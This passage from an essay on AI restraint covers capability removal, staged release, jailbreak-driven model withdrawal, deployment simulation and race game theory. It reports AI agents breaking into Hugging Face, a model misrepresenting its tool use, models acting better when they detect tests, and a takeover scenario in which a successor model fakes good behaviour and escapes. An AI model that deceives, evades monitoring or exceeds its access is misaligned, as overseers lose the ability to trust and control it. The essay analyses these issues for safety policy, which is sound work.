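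A lab can limit how general or autonomous its models are instead of stopping development. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes that developers build powerful tools without combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. A lab could sell a system that designs proteins but can't run a business, or a capable assistant that must ask for approval before it acts.

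Limiting how general and autonomous AI systems are would help most against the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, since a model needs broad abilities and freedom to act before it can take over. It would help less against misuse. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers repurposed a drug-discovery system, which was neither general nor autonomous, to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Limits on autonomy are also hard to maintain after release, because customers can connect a model to their own software and let that software approve every action.

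The narrowest form of restraint is to build a general model but leave out one dangerous ability. Labs are most likely to choose this option because it requires them to give up the least.

### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking

In October 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish. During training, Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. According to Maier (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), the company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

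Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Each model received the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. A model passed if it made the program run code of the model's choosing within three attempts.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
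| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), an article in The Next Web, reported these figures. Moonshot trained a model that was much better at hacking than the one before and avoided some of the increase, rather than reducing a finished model's score from 90.5% to 81%. Without the removal, the score would have risen by about 57 points between the two generations. The removal prevented 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth.

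The remaining five-sixths presumably came mostly from general improvements in programming and reasoning. Repairing a program requires nearly the same understanding as breaking it. Preventing more of the increase would probably have meant accepting a worse programming model, and Moonshot was advertising K3.1 Pro as nearly equal to Anthropic's best on a coding test. Removing data may work better for abilities that depend on specialised facts, such as how to culture a particular pathogen, which are harder for a model to infer from ordinary tasks.

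Removing the data was still worthwhile, because it doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and some attackers will give up when a tool fails. Moonshot also deserves credit for measuring the effect, since a lab that only announces that it has removed dangerous data lets people assume the danger is gone too.

Moonshot defended the release by arguing that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, so it did not extend what attackers could do. It added that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Both points have some force, but an open model can be more dangerous than an equally capable closed one, because Moonshot can't recall K3.1 Pro or stop anyone from training the missing hacking skill back into it. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned of "a persistent and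 irreversible risk of misuse" from open models in general, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Removing one ability from a model is therefore a weak substitute for deciding whether to publish its weights.

### The dispute over cryptography research

Labs can also hold back a line of research while continuing to train models. In December 2026, there was a public dispute over whether labs should keep using AI to look for weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that secures bank accounts and private messages.

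Anthropic had published such work openly in the summer. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted the next day, thought the timing could not be better, because the world was already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematical problems. He thought it was useful to find the bad candidates before everyone depended on them.

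Weaknesses in the cryptography that people already use are harder to handle. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not broken current encryption, but believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. The administration reportedly asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China would steal it, and it was unclear whether all of them did. On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI and disputed the reports of a pause request (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs*).

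Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) recount in *The world is not ending* that on 2 December the NSA publicly called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, while it and other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrencies fell sharply, and even security experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and argued that testing models for this ability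 gives defenders time.

The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who had published an article the day before. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports care about when and how to disclose a discovery, but opposes slowing discovery itself. She argues that cryptography has become trustworthy because people have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in encryption, but no obvious one in letting AI labs search for attacks.

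Her argument is stronger here than it would be for building a new pathogen, because the weaknesses already exist. If the labs stopped, the weaknesses would remain and defenders would know less about them. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which also supports her argument. But both have some of the most capable models in the world, so their success is weaker evidence of how soon a less capable rival could do the same.

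Her distinction between discovery and disclosure doesn't deal with theft. A lab that keeps an attack secret still has a record of it, which someone could steal and use before responsible disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. Many organisations will take longer, and someone could use a stolen attack against them in the meantime. Secrecy also prevents outside cryptographers from examining the findings in the way that Goldwasser values, so they must take the companies' and the government's word that the public is in no immediate danger.

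A sensible restriction would let labs keep looking for weaknesses but defer building working attacks until defenders have replaced the most important systems. Defenders need to know which systems are weak so that they can replace those first. They have much less need for a lab to use the computing power required to turn a weakness into a working attack, which is what a thief would most want. Moonshot couldn't separate hacking from programming, but a lab can decide what its researchers use computing power for. Anthropic and OpenAI may already restrict their research in this way, but they have not published enough for outsiders to tell.

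## The case for deploying with care, and how staged release works

Labs can't fully predict what a new model will do. People who want labs to hold back see this as a reason to wait. Supporters of careful deployment answer that labs can learn some of what they don't know only when people use the model, so a lab that waits may learn little. Their approach, iterative deployment, is to release a model, watch how people use it, fix what goes wrong and apply the lessons to the next model.

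### What a small release can teach

Supporters of staged release argue that some hazards appear only in real use, because testers cannot think of everything that millions of people will try. A small first release should reveal these hazards while the damage is still tolerable. The lab can then correct the model, strengthen its safeguards or withdraw it. Meanwhile, users benefit from the model, and schools, employers and regulators get used to a modest change before a larger one arrives.

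In 2026, OpenAI allowed limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, and the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. Before restoring limited access, it also added monitoring that follows a task from start to finish and gave users more control. All of this happened inside the company, so a lab can evidently find some of the failures that tests miss without releasing a model to the public.

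A small release reveals only fairly common failures. Suppose a lab gives a model to 1,000 people who each have 20 conversations a day for 30 days, and none of the 600,000 conversations goes seriously wrong. A statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the failure rate at three divided by the number of trials, so the lab can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 200,000. If the public has 100 million conversations a day, there could still be 500 serious failures daily. The estimate also assumes that the first thousand users behave like everyone else, which is unlikely if the lab chose them for being trustworthy.

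### Where the argument fails

Limiting the number of users doesn't limit the harm if one user can cause a catastrophe. A lab can find out from a thousand users whether its model gives bad tax advice, but it can't responsibly find out that way whether the model helps people make a pandemic virus. The argument for staged release depends on early failures being small and reversible, which people who fear AI takeover deny.

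If the lab has published the weights, it can apply what it learns only to its next model.

A careful launch also does not address the pre-release dangers METR describes. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes OpenAI as saying that one of the models that broke into Hugging Face "was never intended for public release", so a launch procedure would not have covered it.

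Some harm also develops too slowly to show up in a trial. If students who rely on a chatbot end up learning less, a month of limited access probably won't reveal it.

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that deployment might at some point do more harm than good, for instance by empowering malicious actors or accelerating an unsafe race. In that case, he wrote, OpenAI would "significantly change our plans". One reader, commenting on *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, took this to mean that the company was ready to stop deploying if things went badly. Altman didn't say in that passage how anyone would recognise that the harms had come to outweigh the benefits.

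### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, the text generator it had held back for fear of misuse. In February it published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). It released larger versions in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. By November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

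OpenAI had less control over the timing than this suggests, because two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model in August. OpenAI also published the weights at every step, so it couldn't have withdrawn any version. With hindsight, the caution looks excessive for that model. But OpenAI couldn't have known this in February, and delaying a research tool by nine months was a fairly small sacrifice to find out.

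Labs now usually stage a release by gradually giving more people access to one model, rather than by releasing larger and larger models to everyone. They also usually host the model themselves, so they can withdraw access they have given.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it did not plan to make generally available. The company believed the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access first to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use to give them a head start on fixing flaws.

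Anthropic also planned to launch new safeguards with a less dangerous model, an upcoming Claude Opus, and refine them there before relying on them for a model as capable as Mythos.

The partners found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. They had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which publish their code and often depend on volunteers. It had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

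About five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes among 26,153 findings. That ratio understates the maintainers' work, since only about a tenth of the findings had reached them. Someone has to check each finding first, and many of the remaining ones may not be serious. Still, a head start helps defenders much less if most of it passes while findings wait to be checked.

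In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic was withholding details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic had a reasonable excuse for the secrecy, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but it left outsiders with little information.

In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it in a working attack. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index that mainly measures exploitation. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The UK's AI Security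 Institute had tested Mythos Preview directly, and reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Epoch was less sure about finding flaws. The number of serious flaws on record at 21 notable organisations in May was 262% above its 2025 baseline. But Glasswing had also brought a surge in spending, so older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thought the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms overall and judged better which flaws mattered.

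Epoch's review is better evidence for the restriction than for the publicity. The evidence for a jump in capability is strongest for writing working exploits, which attackers need. Defenders could probably have done much of the searching for vulnerabilities with models already on sale.

### Fable 5 and the first forced withdrawal

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a public version. The change was mostly in the safeguards. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Glasswing partners received the same day without the hacking filters.

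Those filters are classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests. If a request seems to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model by distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Before the launch, it paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour. They found none in over 1,000 hours, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

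Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

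Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more programming requests that are harmless. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

If Anthropic's account is right, 19 days offline was a lot of disruption to close a gap that gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic is an interested party, and it did find something to fix. The suspension also showed that a lab can withdraw a hosted model, but if it can't tell its users apart, it has to withdraw the model from everyone, which is why an order about foreigners cut off Americans too.

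On 26 June, OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that, at the government's request, it would at first release its new models only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) went further, reporting in Fortune that customers needed government clearance. According to Quartz (2026), there were roughly 20 partners, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model while they used it. Quartz added that this went beyond the voluntary review of new models that President Trump had set up on 2 June.

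OpenAI complied but objected to making such restrictions the norm, because they also keep the best tools from defenders. It released GPT-5.6 generally on 9 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration. Outsiders can't judge whether those changes justified the 13-day delay without knowing what they were.

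### Whether holding back stores up a jump

Suppose a lab makes a clearly better model every three months. If it releases each one, the public adapts to four modest changes over a year. If it releases only the fourth, the public has to adapt to a year's progress all at once. Supporters of iterative deployment conclude that delaying releases makes the eventual shock worse.

This follows only if the lab keeps developing models while it withholds them. A lab that also defers training has no better models in reserve. When it resumes, it may have more computing power and new ideas, so progress could be unusually fast, but it would still have to train the models. A lab that does have models in reserve can release them in order, a few months apart, if it is patient. Some people also adapt better by preparing before a public release than by adjusting after it. Software maintainers needed time to patch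 their code before attackers had Mythos, and an early public release wouldn't have given them that time.

Competitors also limit how large a jump in ability one lab can build up by holding models back. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed models on average. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at eight to ten months, using mostly private tests, which are harder to train for. By either estimate, the public will probably get a similar ability from somebody else within a year. That makes a large jump less of a worry, but it also means that a lab acting alone can't give defenders several years to prepare.

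### The gap between labs and the public

*Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a blog post from late June, focuses on the gap. Its concern is a takeover by an AI, or by a few people who control one. In the post's simplified story, a lab uses a model internally to automate AI research, and that model builds a more capable successor. The lab then releases the successor, which takes over if it has the ability and motivation to do so.

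A check at public release may come too late. The catastrophe happens after release, but the internal model shapes the successor's goals before it. By release, the successor may be able to fake good behaviour, escape, or outmanoeuvre the people who want to stop it, and the lab will be under pressure to sell such a useful system. The public has been using a much older model and doesn't realise how far AI has advanced.

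The author therefore recommends that labs and governments not delay public deployment unless they also slow development and internal use. In a footnote, the author goes further and suggests that models that can nearly or fully automate AI research be released publicly before they are used for that research. Giving a model only to selected partners, as in Glasswing, probably misses most of the benefit, because the public still doesn't see what the model can do. The author also suspects that laws whose requirements are triggered by public release, such as California's SB 53, may do more harm than good, but is "far from confident".

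The advice is weakest on misuse. The author accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, which was Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos, but thinks models at that level pose quite a low risk of catastrophe. Epoch gives some reason for more caution. It expected that if these hacking skills became widely available, people would have to patch software much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Faster patching would be costly even if nothing catastrophic happened.

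Public release also helps rivals, who can use the model for their own research or distil it. The author calls this plausibly the biggest downside and guesses that the benefits outweigh it, without estimating either. A lab under pressure from investors will also find it easier to release quickly than to slow its research, and it could cite the post to justify releasing quickly without slowing down. The author acknowledges that delaying public release might be a useful first step towards delaying the rest.

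The post also overstates how long Anthropic held back. It describes Mythos as withheld for "4 months and counting" since internal use began on 24 February. But Anthropic released Fable 5, which has comparable abilities behind filters, after 15 weeks, and the government caused the interruption that followed. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* gives longer gaps for older models, about seven months for GPT-4 and ten for o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It attributes the quicker releases since then largely to competition. Months are an imperfect measure, however, because a lab could get much further ahead in the same 15 weeks if AI speeds up research.

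Anthropic's internal "Model 2", which it disclosed in August, fits the author's worry better than Mythos does. The model was stronger than Mythos 5, and according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plan to release it and was not slowing development broadly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes the company as calling Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", with a smaller jump than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The gap was therefore modest, but Anthropic was doing what the post advises against. It could have answered part of the objection by regularly publishing comparisons between its best internal and public models, so that people would at least know how far behind the public models were.

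### Forecasting a release from old conversations

A lab could avoid some of these trade-offs if it could learn how a model would behave in use without releasing it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes an attempt to do this. OpenAI takes recent conversations that people had with an older model, removes identifying details and deletes the older model's last reply. The new model writes a replacement, and automated graders count how often it misbehaves, which gives OpenAI a forecast. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations to check the forecast.

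OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. Forecasts of how often the misbehaviour occurred had a median error of 1.5-fold. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, about half of the forecasts would fall between 7 and 15 in 100,000.

One forecast was much worse. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator but presented this to the user as a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) attributes most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can reduce.

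They also compared the method with assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. Simulation came closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but was no better on average. Of the 20 behaviours, 11 changed in frequency by at least 1.5-fold, and simulation was closer for 8 of those. This second result is more useful than the overall one, because a lab mainly needs warning when a rate is about to change.

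Another advantage of simulation is that models rarely identify it as a test. A model that detects a test may behave better than it will with customers. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, but nearly 100% of conventional tests.

The method can replace only part of what a lab learns from real use. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and describes it as a complement to deliberate attacks on the model. The conversations it uses also come from people who were using a weaker model. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, for example, would have been a poor guide to what attackers would attempt with Anthropic's Mythos.

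Simulation also needs realistic conversations, and the best ones come from an earlier release. When Williams and colleagues instead used a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. A lab can use the method to make the first stage of a release safer and perhaps shorter, but it would soon run out of relevant data if it stopped releasing models.

### Running a staged release

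These cases suggest the following procedure for a hosted model with dangerous skills.

| Who has access | What the lab measures | When to take the next step | When to stop or step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers only | Misbehaviour in simulated use; how well safeguards resist expert attackers | Rates are below the lab's limits, and attackers have found no universal jailbreak | The lab finds a serious failure it can't explain or fix |
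| A few staff, under monitoring | Behaviour on long tasks; attempts to get round restrictions | The model passes new tests based on every failure so far | The model leaves its test environment or hides what it is doing |
| Vetted defenders | Flaws found, reported and patched; how often filters block legitimate work | Defenders have patched the most important systems, and the filters have worked on a weaker model | An outsider gains access, or a partner misuses the model |
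| The public, with filters | Real misbehaviour compared with the forecast; jailbreaks and their severity; harmless requests blocked | The lab can loosen a filter without making attacks easier | A severe jailbreak appears, or misbehaviour far exceeds the forecast |

The lab should write down its limits before each stage, when it has less reason to loosen them. It should choose the first outside users by how many other people depend on their software, since a list of the lab's largest customers would leave out many volunteer maintainers. It should also include a few researchers who are free to publish criticism.

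Patching and filters need separate checks. Anthropic justified the release of Fable 5 by the strength of its filters, although by late May maintainers had patched few of the serious flaws the company had reported in open-source software. That can be reasonable while the filters work, but if they fail, every unpatched flaw becomes a risk again.

Not every jailbreak justifies a withdrawal. Anthropic is developing a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and has proposed four criteria:

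- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first criterion, so a new filter would have been enough. A lab has an interest in giving jailbreaks of its own model low scores, so someone outside the lab should check the score.

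The lab should also be able to withdraw the model from one group without cutting off everyone, and should practise doing so. Separate tiers of access make this easier. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic kept its public and restricted versions separate when it updated them in September. In October, Anthropic introduced three tiers for security professionals, who can apply for the level that suits their work.

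Each stage should be only moderately larger than the one before. If a stage of 600,000 conversations produces no serious failures, a stage ten times as large could still produce about 30, which a lab can probably investigate one by one. If the lab goes straight to a stage a thousand times as large, it could face about 3,000.

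## Whether one lab's restraint helps when rivals continue

A lab that holds back a dangerous model for three months protects the public from that model for that long. But if a rival finishes a similar model in the meantime and takes less care with it, the public is hardly any safer, and the careful lab has lost customers and some of its influence. Staff at frontier labs often give this as a reason not to slow down alone. Some people go further and argue that a careful lab ought to stay at the frontier.

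### The replacement argument and the reply

The argument goes that somebody will build very capable AI whatever one company does. If a careful lab drops out, a less careful one hires its researchers, wins its customers and takes its place. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

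Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) put more weight on a company's influence over others. A company that succeeds while behaving responsibly can push others to copy it, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He reports that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few candidates do this.

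Amodei also concedes much of the case against him. He thinks the race to the top works best when the lab setting the example is ahead, but acknowledges that being ahead "accelerates the field". He accepts that a lab can set an example from second place, though he thinks the effect is weaker. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. That does more harm than good if, as Mowshowitz believes, even Anthropic's safety practices are woefully inadequate.

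Another problem is that any lab can use the argument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that Elon Musk has indicated he is in the race because it would happen even without him. If three labs each join the race because they think they are the most careful, at least two are wrong.

### A worked example

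The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose somebody is certain to build superintelligence, and the risk of catastrophe is 15% if the careful lab builds it first and 30% if a rival does. Suppose also that the careful lab has a 25% chance of being first if it competes.

If it stays out, the risk is 30%. If it competes and its rivals behave as before, the risk is

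0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 30% = 3.75% + 22.5% = 26.25%.

Competing therefore reduces the risk by 3.75 percentage points if the extra competition doesn't make the rivals rush. If rushing raises their risk by *x* points, the total becomes 26.25 + 0.75*x*, so competing reduces the risk below 30 only if *x* is less than 5.

More generally, let *p* be the careful lab's chance of being first, *c* the risk if it is, and *R* the risk from rivals before it joins. Joining helps only if *x* is less than *p*(*R* − *c*)/(1 − *p*). The table changes one assumption at a time.

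| Assumption changed | Joining helps if rivals' risk rises by less than |
|---|---|
| None | 5 points |
| The careful lab has a 10% chance of being first | 1.7 points |
| The careful lab has a 50% chance of being first | 15 points |
| The careful lab's own risk is 20% | 3.3 points |
| The rivals' risk starts at 20% | 1.7 points |
| The rivals' risk starts at 45% | 10 points |
| Competition raises the careful lab's risk as much as the rivals' | 3.75 points |

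A lab's leaders will be tempted to overestimate their chance of winning and how much safer they are than everyone else, and both errors make joining look better. But *x* could be negative if Amodei is right about the race to the top, in which a lab's example makes its rivals safer. If that example cut the rivals' risk by 3 points, the total would fall to 24%.

This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that somebody is certain to build superintelligence. Suppose there were a one in five chance that the race would stop without the careful lab, perhaps because investors lost interest or governments intervened. The risk from staying out would then be 0.8 × 30%, or 24%. If joining removed that chance, it would raise the risk to 26.25%, even if the rivals became no more reckless.

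A lab that is already at the frontier has a different choice, because leaving may not undo the competition it caused. Suppose joining raised its rivals' risk by 8 points and the total risk from 30% to 32.25%. Joining was a mistake, but if the lab leaves and only half of the 8 points fades, the total will be 34%, so it should stay. This conclusion is convenient for the lab, so outsiders should ask for evidence that its rivals would keep rushing if it left.

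Slowing down for a while is also different from leaving. Suppose the rivals' risk is still 30%, and a delay cuts the careful lab's chance of being first from 25% to 22%. If the lab wastes the time, the total risk rises from 26.25% to 26.7%. If it uses the time to cut its own risk from 15% to just under 13%, the total risk is no higher than it was without the delay. The replacement argument is therefore a weak reason to refuse a short pause that would fix a known problem.

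Competition from rivals is even less of an excuse when the harm comes from the lab's own mistakes. If OpenAI had stopped its agents before they broke into Hugging Face, that would not have caused a rival's agents to break in instead. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic. That is a reason for those companies to fix their systems too.

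### The prisoner's dilemma

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in game theory where each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both act selfishly than if they both cooperate. The table gives illustrative scores for two labs, with the first lab's score listed first.

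| | Second lab slows | Second lab races |
|---|---|---|
| First lab slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First lab races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second lab slows, the first gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the second races, the first gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better for the first lab in either case, and the same is true for the second. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed.

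A promise to slow down doesn't help, because each lab gains by breaking it. The outcome changes only if someone changes what labs gain from racing, for example by fining those that do.

But the labs may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. The score of 4 makes sense only if winning the race is good for the winner. If winning also brings a serious chance of catastrophe, that score might be only 2.5. Each lab would then prefer to slow down as long as the other did, and race only if the other raced. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. In this situation, a promise can work if each lab can check that the other is keeping it.

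### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to states, arguing that a state could want a moratorium on superintelligence for purely selfish reasons.

Their model has two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, and each chooses once between racing and pausing. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and wins has none. If there is no catastrophe, the winner scores 1 and the loser scores 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when *W* is 1. If there is a catastrophe, both states score −*C*, whichever one caused it.

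When both states make the same choice, the Frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ is technological uncertainty. If σ is small, even a small lead is nearly decisive. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^*B*, where *B* is the risk it takes divided by σ. With a risk of 0.15 and σ at 0.1, *B* is 1.5, and racing raises an evenly matched state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

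A state compares the expected scores from racing and pausing, which gives two thresholds for *C*. Let *s* be the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85) and *q* the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice.

- It should pause if its rival pauses when *C* is at least *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1.
- It should pause even if its rival races when *C* is at least *sW*(e^*B* − 1)*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1.

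The table applies these formulas to two evenly matched states, so *q* is 0.5. The first three rows use settings from the paper, and the last uses a lower risk from racing.

| Setting | Pause if the rival does, when *C* is at least | Pause regardless, when *C* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
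| Smaller prize (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15% | 2.9 | 5.2 |

In the first row, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption, and it includes the prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in the Trust world, a stag hunt in which they can settle on a joint pause or a joint race, depending on what each expects from the other. Above 8.9 times, they are in the Safe Harmony world, where both pause without needing any assurance.

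A cautious leader should worry most about the fourth world, Subversion. Suppose the Frontrunner would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, with the other settings as in the first row. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races, because the Laggard has little to lose and sees a chance to overtake.

Most people would consider human extinction far more than 1.6 times as bad as winning the race is good, so the model makes a joint pause look easy to justify. But this result depends heavily on the model's assumption that a pausing state takes no risk and can still win. Such a pause is more like slow, perfectly safe development than a halt. A real moratorium might remove only part of the risk while delaying the benefits for decades.

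The 15% is also a judgement, which Roussel and colleagues based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. The model assumes that both states accept the same figures for the risk and the cost, but a government that thinks racing is safe will race regardless of the model's results.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model also simplifies by having states choose only once, act as single decision-makers and stop racing when one of them succeeds. They expect that adding more countries would leave less room for a pause, while uncertainty about who is ahead would leave more. They also argue that governments are becoming more worried about losing control, citing polls, summits and new safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government considers losing control worse than losing to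 a rival. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

Labs are probably closer to being in a prisoner's dilemma than states are. A company can lose no more than it owns, so a catastrophe that kills a million strangers may cost its shareholders no more than an ordinary bankruptcy. The company's leaders may care about those deaths, but investors can replace these leaders with people who care less.

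### Four ways to slow down together

In January 2026, Amodei still thought slowing AI development was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). Anthropic soon changed its position, and on 4 June, according to Axios, it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.

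At the end of July, employees of rival labs published a joint petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,200 people signed it, including Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Both companies endorsed the petition, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

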